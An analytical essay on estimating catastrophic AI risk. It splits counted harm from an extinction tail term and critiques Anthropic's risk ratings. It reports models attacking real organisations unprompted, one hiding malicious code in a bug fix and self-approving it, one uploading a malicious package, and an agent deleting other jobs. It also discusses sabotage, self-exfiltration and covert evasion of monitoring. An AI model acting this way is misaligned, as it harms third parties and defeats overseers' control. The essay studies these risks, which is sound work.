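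Trained networks are much harder. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained networks. The centre would consider it "a major research breakthrough" to match random sampling on most of the larger ones, including one with only 432 parameters. Leading AI models may have trillions of parameters. In *Returning to ARC*, the centre's new executive director says he cannot predict from the workings of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 how often it will solve simple maths problems. He gives the centre about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

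The programme also assumes that someone can build a "catastrophe detector", software that recognises when a model proposes a catastrophic action. The Alignment Research Center does not know how to build one. Its default plan is to give a weaker but trusted AI system plenty of time to examine the proposal. A stronger model might still devise a catastrophe that the weaker one could not recognise. The stronger model might also anticipate an opportunity after release that the testers had not thought of, and even a perfect calculation for the testers' inputs would miss that opportunity.

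### From a dangerous action to extinction

All these methods estimate how often a model produces some output. Extinction would depend on what happened next. An assessor who wants to use the measurements can split the tail probability into three factors:

p ≈ messages per year × dangerous actions per message × probability that a dangerous action leads to extinction

The approximation works when the result is small and the actions are roughly independent. Developers can read the first factor from their records. They can measure the second if the actions are common enough, but nobody has direct data on the third.

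How much an assessor can measure depends on what counts as a dangerous action. The rates below are invented, and model A again receives 100 billion messages a year. The last column gives the probability of extinction per action at which p reaches model A's dominance threshold:

| Dangerous action | Rate per message | Expected number per year | Break-even probability of extinction per action |
|---|---|---|---|
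| Ignoring an instruction to stop | 1 in 100,000 | 1 million | 1 in 80 trillion |
| Disabling its own monitoring | 1 in 10 billion | 10 | 1 in 800 million |
| Trying to take control from humans | 1 in 10¹⁷ | 1 in a million | 1 in 80 |

Choosing a different definition moves the uncertainty from one factor to another without reducing it. Developers could measure the rate in the first row before release by replaying conversations, but they would then have to judge whether the chance that one such action leads to extinction is above or below one in 80 trillion. The remaining question in the last row is much easier to think about, since experts can at least debate whether an attempt to take control would succeed more than once in 80 tries. But no current method can measure that row's rate of one in 10¹⁷.

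Near misses can provide some of the missing evidence. To cause extinction, an action would probably have to get past several safeguards, such as automatic monitoring, human review and the developer's ability to shut the model down. If developers recorded 200 dangerous actions and monitoring missed 4 of them, the estimated chance of evading monitoring would be 2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 5%. This estimate would be useful, but it would cover only one safeguard and would probably be too low, because developers can't record actions that nobody discovered.

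Near misses are also informative only if a catastrophe would develop in the same way. *Returning to ARC* argues that nothing conceptually surprising has to change between a model that tries to hack the AI platform Hugging Face for a reward and one that would try to take over the US government. On that view, the model only has to become more capable, so smaller incidents are relevant evidence. Someone who expects a future model to behave well until it is sure that a takeover would succeed would learn much less from them.

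Assessors have no near misses to draw on for the later steps. RareTrap can estimate each stage because researchers can generate as many examples as they need, but nobody can let a thousand AI systems escape human control to see how many cause extinction. Assessors can study how fragile power grids are or how people respond to disasters, but they still have to judge how an uncontrolled system would use what it had. The director relies on the same kind of judgement, rather than a measured rate, when he says that existing systems won't take over because "a few lines of defense" remain, and when he puts the overall chance of an AI takeover at roughly 20 to 30%.

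The measured factor does not set a useful upper limit on p. If a behaviour is slightly too rare for OpenAI's method to detect, model A could still exhibit it 500,000 times a year. Finding no examples in the simulation is therefore compatible with any value of p, unless the assessor also has reason to think that a single action is very unlikely to end in extinction.

Measurement can still remove part of a disagreement. Suppose one assessor's estimate of how often model A ignores an instruction to stop is 100 times the other's, and their estimate of how likely each case is to lead to extinction is 1,000 times the other's. Their tail terms then differ by a factor of 100,000. They replay a large sample of conversations and agree on a rate of one in 100,000. The first assessor thinks one such action in 10 trillion would lead to extinction, which gives a tail term of 800 deaths. The second thinks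 it is one in 10 quadrillion, which gives 0.8 deaths. The remaining thousandfold gap is much larger than even a 21-fold error in the rate, like the one for calculator hacking.

Measurement can help rankings more than scores. If model B ignores instructions more often than model A, and each case is equally dangerous, B has both a higher death count and a higher tail term. B is then more harmful whatever the chance of extinction, so the assessors' priors no longer affect the order. OpenAI's method is fairly good at this kind of comparison. When rates of disallowed content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between successive models, it correctly predicted whether they rose or fell in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's older test was right in 7.

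If the two measurements conflict, the ranking again depends on judgement. Suppose model A ignores instructions a million times a year and model B 500,000 times. Model A has caused 900 fewer deaths, so it ranks as more harmful only if more than about one in 4.4 trillion of these actions leads to extinction. This assumes that the two models' actions are equally dangerous. If model A is more capable, it may be better at evading the safeguards, and replayed conversations would not show how much better.

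## How do AI developers rate catastrophic misalignment in practice?

Measurements don't show how likely a dangerous action is to end in disaster, so assessors have to judge it. Anthropic makes that judgement about its own models and publishes the result. Its second Risk Report, from August 2026, defines misalignment risk as an expected total of catastrophic harm, which is close to the tail term, pS. Anthropic's verbal rating of this total was "very low" in February and "low" in August, although no model had caused a catastrophe in between and Anthropic's own argument still pointed to "very low".

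### What Anthropic adds up

The August report covers Mythos 5, which is available to invited customers, and the slightly more capable Model 2, which Anthropic does not currently plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi quotes the report's definitions and disputes many of its claims.

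Anthropic calls a computation inside a model misaligned if it meets two conditions. A reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution, the company's written principles for its models. It also has to influence the model's output, or plausibly be able to. Honest mistakes don't count. The risk is the expected catastrophic harm from all such computations, after subtracting whatever people manage to prevent:

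Risk = natural misalignment through eight listed pathways + natural misalignment through other pathways + engineered misalignment

Misalignment is natural if no person or AI system caused it on purpose. In the first two pathways, a model undermines safety research by quietly putting in less effort or sabotaging particular projects. In the next two, it helps future misaligned models by hiding weaknesses in code or corrupting their training data. In the fifth and sixth, it copies itself to outside computers or keeps running inside the company without permission. In the last two, it undermines research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

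Anthropic splits the first term of the sum again, into known misalignment, unknown pervasive misalignment and unknown context-dependent misalignment. Misalignment is known if Anthropic has reason to think it exists. Pervasive misalignment shows up across a broad range of inputs, so testers would expect to come across it, while the context-dependent kind appears so rarely that they could miss it. For each of the three:

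Risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that nobody prevents

| Misalignment | Factor | Rating | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Probability | High | Observed behaviour |
| Known | Harm | Low | Observed behaviour and an argument about the models' aims |
| Known | Share not prevented | Low | Argument about monitoring |
| Unknown, pervasive | Probability | Very low | Record of earlier models, alignment tests, training experiments |
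| Unknown, pervasive | Harm | No separate rating | None |
| Unknown, pervasive | Share not prevented | Somewhat low | Argument |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Probability and harm together | Low | Argument from experience and from limited ability |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Share not prevented | Low | Argument about monitoring |

Only the high rating is based on observation alone. Anthropic has seen its models misbehave, so it knows that some misalignment exists. Every low rating also requires an inference, either from what the models have done to what they would do or from what staff have noticed to what they would notice.

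Anthropic also relies on arguments to rate the other two terms of the sum. It considers the risk from unlisted pathways low because it tried to think of every plausible one. thezvi replies that dealing with eight dangers is weak evidence about a ninth if the company prepared for those eight in particular. Anthropic also considers engineered misalignment a low risk, because hiding it would be difficult and few people would have a motive. thezvi points out that if engineered misalignment alone is a "low" risk, the total can't be "very low", because a sum of harms can't be smaller than any one of its terms.

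### Getting caught at least once

Anthropic's main argument about monitoring is that a model would have to try many times to cause a catastrophe, that some attempts would happen where the company monitors its models, and that staff would notice at least one and act in time.

The argument is strong if the attempts are independent. If each has a 10% chance of being noticed, the chance that 50 attempts all go unnoticed is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But two attempts would both go unnoticed 81% of the time, and a model that acted only where nobody was looking could make any number of attempts without being noticed.

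Anthropic's monitoring of its agents has had gaps. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report's cybersecurity aspects, describes how an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, outside the automatic monitoring. The agent started further agents, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, though monitoring still does not cover all use of sensitive systems.

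thezvi's objection is that noticing an attempt may not be enough. Staff already see and tolerate a certain amount of misbehaviour, so a dangerous attempt would have to look different from the rest before anyone treated it as a warning.

### Why hidden abilities matter so much

The first of the report's eight claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. These are the abilities a model would need to undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on, such as planning without leaving a trace in its written reasoning.

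Anthropic has not seen severe pervasive misalignment in earlier models, in tests or in its own use of the models, and it treats this as evidence that there is none. But if a dangerous model could hide its misalignment, finding none would barely lower the odds of danger. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if such misalignment were present.

Anthropic had described the problem in its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) on an earlier model, Mythos Preview. A misaligned model might do nothing suspicious for many months after release to avoid getting caught. Anthropic wrote that good behaviour would not be sufficient evidence of alignment in that case. It considered the case very unlikely for models no more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, because their covert abilities were limited and some intermediate failure would have given a warning.

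Capability tests directly support the first claim. The models did badly at reasoning without writing their thoughts down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions and at choosing when to act. This is better evidence than a clean record alone, because if a model can't hide, people can see any misbehavior. But thezvi notes that a model with strong covert abilities might also conceal them in the test. He still thinks the claim is probably true for now, and expects it to become less so.

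Later results support that expectation. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, a newer version, was among the most capable models the company had tested at controlling the contents of its written reasoning and completing covert side tasks. In the same evaluation, Anthropic reported that monitoring found no long-horizon strategic deception or evasion of oversight. The first result makes the second weaker evidence of alignment, since monitoring is more likely to find nothing when a model is better at hiding, whatever its aims. An assessor who accepted the August argument for Mythos 5 would need a new reason to extend it to Mythos 5.1.

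### The harm term contains another forecast

Anthropic mostly rates the chance that one of its models will make a later catastrophe more likely, rather than the chance that the model will kill people directly. For example, a model might spoil research that would have made a future system safe.

Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (February 2026) prioritises actions that could raise the probability of a "transformative global catastrophe" by at least half. According to the report, if a model took such an action, the expected harm would be about half as large as the expected harm from the catastrophe itself.

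That makes the severity depend on a second probability. Suppose the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. For an assessor who puts its probability at 10%, an increase to 15% adds 400 million expected deaths. For an assessor who starts at 0.1%, an increase to 0.15% adds 4 million. The two could agree about what the model is likely to do and still disagree a hundredfold about the harm. Disagreements of this size about AI catastrophe are common in the surveys of experts and forecasters.

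### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has rated this risk at least five times since the autumn of 2025:

| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Mainly Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
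| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave the first rating as practice for later reports. The June entry comes from the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which describes the two models' abilities and risks. The card's summary at first rated the alignment risk "low", but Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" on 25 June to match a later section.

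Anthropic's definition of the threat changed between ratings. In February, it included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. By April, Anthropic had excluded honest mistakes, and the August definition excludes them too. The August rating of "low" therefore covers fewer kinds of failure than the February rating of "very low", so the increase under a constant definition could be larger than the two ratings suggest.

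The April rating rose partly because Mythos Preview was much more capable than Opus 4.6. Anthropic had argued that a new model would probably be safe because similar earlier models had been, and it gave this argument less weight after an unusually big jump in ability. It had also seen the model take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks and, in rare cases with earlier versions, actively conceal what it was doing. Anthropic did not think this behavior significantly raised the risk of serious harm.

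In August, Anthropic's claims about the eight pathways still implied a "very low" risk, but the company chose "low" out of caution, citing increased uncertainty. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* attributes that uncertainty mainly to a test of Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body.

### The incidents of summer 2026

AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times with several models between 25 and 28 July. It had removed the usual safeguards and deliberately given the models internet access. In ten of the runs, a model took action against real targets without being told to. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project by hiding it in a genuine bug fix, and used a second account to approve the change.

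The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says the report was published on 14 August and covers the period up to 15 July. The AISI test took place after that period, so Anthropic could have left the evidence for the next report, but it changed the rating in response. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models attacked real organisations during cyber evaluations. It found them by reviewing 141,006 runs. thezvi points out that it did this review only after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter that Anthropic had not fully answered whether these were the only incidents.

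In the incident that most concerned Anthropic, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. The model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, but the environment contained clear evidence that it was on the real internet, and the model's actions were consistent with knowing this. When Anthropic then edited the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions.

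That experiment matters more for p than the incident alone. If the model had stopped once the setting was clearly real, an assessor could have attributed the attack to a misunderstanding that would not recur in ordinary use. Because the model continued, at least some of the behaviour would probably recur there.

The incidents do not give a reliable rate. Three cases in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, while ten in 122 is about one in 12, nearly 4,000 times as high. The two sets of runs involved different tasks, models and safeguards, and the reviewers may not have counted the same kinds of action. An assessor would have to decide which set was more like normal use before using either figure to calculate p.

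Anthropic considered the known misalignment concerning but did not rate any of the observed behaviour as catastrophic. It thought the models were trying too hard to complete their tasks rather than pursuing a hidden aim. On that interpretation, the incidents are little evidence of a patient, deceptive model, and could even be weak evidence against one, since Mythos 5 wrote down much of what it was thinking. They are much more worrying to an assessor who expects a catastrophe to come from a model that will do anything to finish a task.

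The failures in cyber evaluations also bear on the share of harm that people would prevent. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. It paused its external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and strengthened the environments. The failures do not directly test the argument about catching a model at least once, which mainly concerns Anthropic's internal use, but they do show that models could attack real organisations without the company noticing at the time.

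### Is greater uncertainty a reason to raise the rating?

Anthropic's definition of risk arguably required the change, because greater uncertainty can raise expected harm even when the best guess does not change. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* instead calls the change a precautionary increase that the company's formal reasoning did not require.

If an assessor's lognormal spread widens from half an order of magnitude to a whole one and the median stays the same, the expected harm rises about sevenfold. So if the summer's incidents made Anthropic less sure of its claims, a higher rating follows from the definition. thezvi disputes many of the individual claims but agrees that the uncertainty alone justifies "low".

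Better capability tests would reduce some of this uncertainty, but models are becoming too capable for the existing ones to measure. Axios reports that Anthropic was less confident in one of its assessments of Model 2 than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer register increases in ability. When a test stops distinguishing between models, assessors have to rely on their priors.

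### What outside reviewers concluded

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of these reports. In its review of the pilot report, METR (2025) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. Its main disagreement with the report was over whether Opus 4 could be doing a significant amount of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without Anthropic's evaluations making this obvious. METR thought this was possible in theory but unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities, and said that the disagreement slightly reduced its confidence in the conclusion.

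Anthropic published its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR (2026) set out the four general claims behind the report. The first is that models trained under Anthropic's current practices are relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own. METR agreed with the report's overall conclusion but considered several of the subclaims weak.

METR was more critical of a different part of the February Risk Report, in which Anthropic rated the risk of AI automating research too quickly as "very low". In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion, even though Anthropic had given it additional non-public material. The conclusion could still be true even if the argument for it is inadequate.

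The August report had not had an external review of this kind when thezvi wrote about it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had been authorized to request one since April but had not done so. Earlier in the year, a METR employee had spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has since fixed. The report also includes a review by Claude, which raises one of thezvi's concerns, that Anthropic may end up training its models to do well on the alignment assessment.

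Reviews of this kind partly correct for dependence on one assessor's prior. METR can find a weak step that Anthropic missed, and it has no model of its own to sell. But when the disagreement is about how likely a model is to have a property that no test reveals, the reviewer has to rely on judgement too. For example, METR rejected the argument that the evaluations would reveal instinctual reasoning, then judged such reasoning unlikely on other grounds.

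### Words instead of numbers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires these reports, and Anthropic says on its page of changes to the policy that they "quantify risk". But the overall ratings are in words, and the definitions above don't give numerical equivalents for them.

A reader therefore can't tell how much changed between February and August. Suppose that both words describe the tail probability of model A, the invented model with 100 counted deaths, and that "low" means ten times "very low". If "very low" is one in a million, the step to "low" raises the model's score from 8,100 to 80,100, and extinction accounts for most of both scores. If "very low" is one in a billion, the score rises only from 108 to 180, and extinction accounts for less than half of each.

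Anthropic has not always distinguished "low" from "very low" either. In its February report, it rates three of four risks "very low", some with a qualification, and then describes each of them as "low". Both descriptions can be true, since a very low risk is also low, but this usage and the June correction suggest that the difference between the words was too imprecise to support much of a conclusion on its own.

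Verbal ratings also can't be multiplied or added. Anthropic's formula multiplies three factors for each kind of misalignment, so if one reader takes each rating to mean a number ten times higher than another reader does, their results will differ by a factor of a thousand. With verbal ratings, the formula can't show when several "low" risks add up to a higher one. Nobody can check a verbal rating against a record of outcomes, which is hard even for numerical forecasts of rare events.

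A numerical rating would have disadvantages too. If Anthropic published a tail probability of 3.2 in a million, readers might take it for a measurement, although the company could not defend the second digit and perhaps not even the order of magnitude. A verbal rating is obviously rough. It can also compare models without stating a level of risk, as the April rating did. Customers and regulators can learn something about Mythos Preview from "higher than for previous models" even if they disagree with Anthropic about how dangerous the previous models were.

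An order-of-magnitude range for each factor would keep most of these advantages. Anthropic could say, for instance, that it puts the probability of unknown pervasive misalignment between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Readers could then substitute their own figures and see which factor mattered most.

OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because, Axios reports, it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. Under a rule like this, a developer can restrict a release if a model may have crossed a capability threshold, without estimating the expected harm. Such a rule also provides no figure to compare with Anthropic's "low", since a model can be highly capable and still unlikely to misuse its abilities.

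### Does the rating record more than judgement?

Anthropic publishes the separate claims behind its rating, so critics can say exactly which ones they reject. METR rejected one claim about Opus 4 and reported how far this lowered its confidence. thezvi accepts that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely in these models, but rejects the claim that people would probably prevent its harm, because undetected misalignment is hard to act on.

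New evidence also affects particular claims. In April, the larger jump in ability weakened the argument from earlier models. The attack on Hugging Face made Anthropic less confident that severe misalignment would arise only in models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Mythos 5.1's better covert abilities are direct evidence about the first claim. These are all observations of AI systems, so an assessor with a fixed opinion about extinction would still have reason to respond to them.

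For the August rating, however, Anthropic departed from the formula. Its claims implied a rating of "very low", but it chose a different one because it was less certain of those claims. That was probably the right decision, and Anthropic disclosed it. But this adjustment, the most important in the report, was made outside the formula, and Anthropic did not state its size.

Evidence therefore explains the direction of the change in the rating much better than it explains the level. After the summer's incidents, most assessors would presumably agree that the risk from Mythos 5 was higher than they had thought. But two assessors whose initial estimates differed by a factor of a million could both triple them, accept each step of Anthropic's argument and call the result "low".

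## What is gained by reporting bulk and tail separately?

Someone who knows only that model A scores 8,100 can't tell how many of those deaths testers counted and how many an assessor estimated. An organisation could fix this by publishing the bulk and tail terms as two figures instead of adding them together. Risk analysts have recommended similar things for decades, though often because they worried that an average would hide a catastrophe. An expected-harm score has the opposite problem, because the catastrophic term can be large enough to obscure everything else.

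### Two figures and their sources

Suppose again that an assessor puts the tail probability at 1.2 in a million for model A and one in a million for model B. The published table would look like this:

| | Counted deaths (B) | Expected deaths from extinction (pS) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 9,600 |
| Model B | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Source | Testers' records for one year of use | The assessor's estimate of p, multiplied by 8 billion |

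A single score would rank model A as slightly more harmful, at 9,700 against 9,000. Two columns show that this ranking comes entirely from a difference of 0.2 in a million between two estimates. A second panel with a very different view of extinction would publish the same first column if it used the same records.

If one model is better in one column and at least as good in the other, anyone who accepts the entries can conclude that it is less harmful, even if they disagree about how much weight each column deserves. Model A would meet this condition if the assessor gave both models the same p. In the table above, neither model meets it, so the organisation would publish no ranking. That could happen often if more capable models tend to do better in the first column and worse in the second.

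### Letting readers supply the probability

The organisation could also leave p out altogether. It would publish B, S and the break-even probabilities, and readers would compare these with their own estimates. For the two models, with a regulator's limit of 10,000 expected deaths, the break-even probabilities are:

| Verdict | True if |
|---|---|
| Extinction outweighs model A's counted deaths | p is above 1 in 80 million |
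| Extinction outweighs model B's counted deaths | p is above 1 in 8 million |
| Model A exceeds the limit | p is above 1 in 808,000 |
| Model B exceeds the limit | p is above 1 in 889,000 |
| Model A is more harmful than model B | Model A's p is higher by more than 1 in 8.9 million |

Readers can often use such a table without settling on a precise value for p. Anyone who puts p between one in a billion and one in 10 million can see that both models meet the limit, so two readers can reach the same verdict even if their estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of 100.

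The last row is harder to use because it requires an estimate of p for each model. A reader who adopts 1 in 800 million for model B, the figure derived earlier from the superforecasters' median, would rank model A as more harmful only if A's p were at least 91 times B's. With the AI experts' figure of 1 in 4 million, A's p would need to be only 45% higher. The first reader can probably dismiss a 91-fold difference, but the second probably can't rule out one of 45%.

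Publishing S matters too, because readers who also count future generations can then lower every probability in the table to match.

The printed probabilities might influence the estimates that readers compare with them. Examples of rare events may have lowered people's answers in the "1 in X" experiment, so an organisation would be wise to ask readers for their own p before showing them the table.

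### Risk as a list instead of a product

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave the best-known argument against reducing risk to one number. They were consultants who worked on nuclear power, among other hazards. In their view, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answers form a list of triplets:

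R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

Each s is a scenario, p is its probability and x is the damage it would do. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to say that risk is probability *and* consequence. They objected to the common definition, probability times consequence, because it treats an unlikely disaster and a likely minor loss as the same thing. By that definition, a one in a million chance of killing all 8 billion people is the same as killing 8,000 people for certain.

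They drew the whole list as a curve, with damage on the horizontal axis and the probability of at least that much damage on the vertical axis. The expected damage is the area under the curve. For model A, the curve stays close to 1 up to 100 deaths, then drops to p and stays there up to 8 billion. If p is one in a million, about 99% of the area lies in a strip one millionth high and 8 billion deaths long. A reader can see this from the curve but not from the total of 8,100 expected deaths.

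Kaplan and Garrick thought even a single curve was not enough, because analysts are also unsure where to draw it. They recommended a family of curves, each with a stated level of confidence. An analyst can still average the family into one number, but this involves "a great loss of information".

They also answered the objection that no list of scenarios is ever complete. The analyst adds a final category, "other", for everything nobody has thought of, and gives it a probability. The analyst then uses Bayes' theorem to update that probability on the evidence that nothing in the category has happened yet. For extinction, this evidence is again only the absence of the event so far, so the result would still depend heavily on the prior.

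### Dividing outcomes into ranges

A list of scenarios may be too long for a busy official to use. In 1984, E. L. Asbeck and Yacov Haimes published a compromise, the partitioned multiobjective risk method. *Multiobjective risk-impact analysis method* describes its purpose as overcoming the difficulty of putting catastrophes and more frequent, less harmful events on one scale. Analysts typically divide outcomes into three ranges by probability, according to Mitsiopoulos and Haimes (1989), in *Generalized Quantification of Risk Associated with Extreme Events*. They then calculate a conditional expectation for each range, which is the damage to expect if an event in that range occurs:

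expected damage within a range = (sum of probability × damage over the range) / (probability of the range)

Haimes (1992), in *Risk of Extreme Events and the Fallacy of the Expected Value*, argued that the ordinary average is not enough because managers care most about the particular case in front of them, and an average over many similar cases can mislead them about it.

For example, *Risk Analysis for Dam Safety Evaluation* (Stedinger, Heath and Thompson, 1996) compares a hypothetical dam with a modified version that has a wider spillway and a higher wall. The existing dam has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year, and failure would do $70 million of damage. The modified dam has about a 1 in 100,000 chance, but failure would do $100 million of damage because the dam is higher. The wider spillway also lets more water through in some smaller floods. Expected damage is $480,800 a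 year for the existing dam and $484,100 for the modified one. These figures differ by less than 1%, although the existing dam is about ten times as likely to fail.

Both dams do $0.4 million of expected damage in the most common range, which covers everything more frequent than a 1 in 100 flood. The other two ranges depend on where the analyst draws the line between them:

| Extreme range starts at | Dam | Middle range ($ million) | Extreme range ($ million) |
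|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Existing | 8.02 | 70 |
| 1 in 100,000 | Modified | 8.32 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Existing | 7.45 | 70 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Modified | 8.26 | 23 |

With the line at 1 in 100,000, the existing dam is at least as good in every range, and the modification looks like a waste of money. The modified dam is far better in the extreme range if the line is at 1 in 10,000. Its average damage in that range is $23 million, because it fails in a tenth of the range, causing $100 million of damage, and in the rest survives floods that cause about $14 million on average (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 14.4 ≈ 23).

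Stedinger and colleagues thought this sensitivity was reason enough to question the method. They also found the conditional figures hard to use. An official can't easily decide whether to spend $15 million on construction to cut the damage from a very rare flood from $70 million to $23 million, because the comparison leaves out how rare the flood is. They suggested multiplying each figure by the probability of its range. With the line at 1 in 10,000, the extreme range then contributes $7,000 a year to expected damage for the existing dam and $2,300 for the modified one.

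The same correction is essential for AI. If the extreme range contains only extinction, the expected damage within it is 8 billion deaths for every model, however safe or dangerous. Multiplying this by the probability of the range, p, gives pS, which can differ between models. It also makes the table depend on p again.

### Can moving the line change the verdict?

The split between B and pS leaves out harms that are too rare to count but fall short of extinction. An organisation that reports two figures has to assign these harms to one of them. Frohwein and Lambert (2000), in *Risk of Extreme Events in Multiobjective Decision Trees Part 1. Severe Events*, assume that the decision-maker chooses the threshold for an extreme event in advance.

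Suppose that each model could also cause an attack that kills a million people. The chance is 1 in 10,000 a year for model A and 3 in 10,000 for model B, which adds 100 expected deaths for A and 300 for B. Suppose too that the assessor puts the probability of extinction at 3 in 100 million for model A and 2 in 100 million for model B, so the tail terms are 240 and 160. The table then depends on whether the attack counts as part of the bulk or the tail:

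| | Model A, bulk | Model B, bulk | Model A, tail | Model B, tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in the tail | 100 | 1,000 | 340 | 460 |
| Attack in the bulk | 200 | 1,300 | 240 | 160 |

Model A is better in both columns if the attack is counted in the tail, but if it is counted in the bulk, model B has the better tail and the models can't be ranked. A developer that wanted model A to look clearly safer could choose to count the attack in the tail.

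Moving the line between bulk and tail can create or remove a clear win, but it can't turn a clear win for model A into one for model B. A model that is better in both columns must also have the better total, and the totals are 440 and 1,460 wherever the line falls. The single score avoids the problem because it needs no line.

An organisation can also avoid relying on one line by publishing the expected harm from all events above several thresholds. Stedinger and colleagues recommend a continuous version of this for dams, written C\*(x), where x is the threshold. For the two models it would give:

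| Counting only events that kill more than | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 people | 440 | 1,460 |
| 10,000 people | 340 | 460 |
| 10 million people | 240 | 160 |

Separate reporting lets readers see that model A is better unless they care only about the very largest disasters. But a model then has to do better in more comparisons before everyone can agree that it is safer.

### The social cost of carbon

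The US government put a tail figure beside its averages in 2010, when it estimated the social cost of carbon. Agencies needed the estimate to weigh the benefits of regulations that reduce emissions. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2010) describes how officials ran three economic models with five scenarios for the world economy and three discount rates, which determine how much future damage counts today. That produced 45 probability distributions. The group condensed them into four values for a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2010, in 2007 dollars:

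| Average, 5% discount rate | Average, 3% | Average, 2.5% | 95th percentile, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.70 | $21.40 | $35.10 | $64.90 |

The group included the last value to represent damage further out in the tail, mainly because of risk aversion. People may be willing to pay more to avoid an unlikely disaster than to avoid a likelier, smaller loss with the same expected cost. Averages don't reflect this preference, and neither does an expected-harm score, so separate figures for the bulk and the tail would help readers who think extinction is worse than its expected deaths suggest.

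The tail figure also showed a disagreement between models that the averages had largely hidden. In one scenario, at a 3% discount rate, the DICE and PAGE models gave similar averages of $35.80 and $39.50, but their 95th percentiles were $70.80 and $142.40. PAGE treats most of its inputs as uncertain, while DICE uses fixed values for most of its inputs, which probably explains part of the gap. The third model, FUND, leaves out catastrophic damage and gave a 95th percentile of $39.70. A reader who trusted PAGE more than the others could have adjusted the tail figure without much changing the central estimate.

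A percentile would be a poor choice for extinction, however. The 95th percentile is the level of harm that has a 5% chance of being exceeded, and it doesn't depend on how far above that level the worst outcomes are. If model A reliably causes about 100 deaths a year, its 95th percentile is about 100 whether p is zero or one in a thousand. An organisation that copied the carbon table exactly would leave extinction out of its tail column.

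The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Climate Change* page shows the same four columns after a 2013 update. The National Academies' *Assessment of Approaches to Updating the Social Cost of Carbon* (2016) recommended treating low and high values symmetrically at each discount rate. An assessor who followed this advice would publish both a low and a high estimate of p. For extinction, the low estimate would often make the tail term negligible, which is useful for readers to know.

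### Two views of the same survey

The online dashboard for the Delphi study of 24 AI risks lets readers choose between an average and a tail figure. By default, MIT's *Severity Rankings* sort the risks by the share of answers in the top category, "catastrophic". Readers can switch to average severity on a 1-to-5 scale or see the full distribution.

Ranking risks by average severity can give a different order from ranking them by the share of catastrophic answers. Suppose experts give one risk a 10% chance of catastrophe, at level 5, and a 90% chance of harm at level 1. Its average severity is 1.4. If they put another risk at level 2 for certain, its average is 2, so it ranks higher by average severity even though the first risk has a larger share of catastrophic answers. The average gives catastrophe little weight here because the scale stops at 5, a cap like the one on the misuse scores.

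MIT's *Severity × Likelihood Scatterplot* puts expected severity on one axis and the likelihood of significant harm on the other, without multiplying them. A risk above and to the right of another is worse on both measures. But both measures come from the experts' judgements, so the chart doesn't separate evidence from opinion as B and pS do.

### Choosing between models

Someone who has to choose a model must eventually combine the two columns, which requires an exchange rate between them even if nobody writes it down. Suppose that a government may approve only one of the models in the first table. Model A has 900 fewer counted deaths than model B and 1,600 more expected deaths from extinction. Approving model A makes sense only if each expected death from extinction counts for less than about 0.56 of a counted death, and approving model B implies a weight of at least that much.

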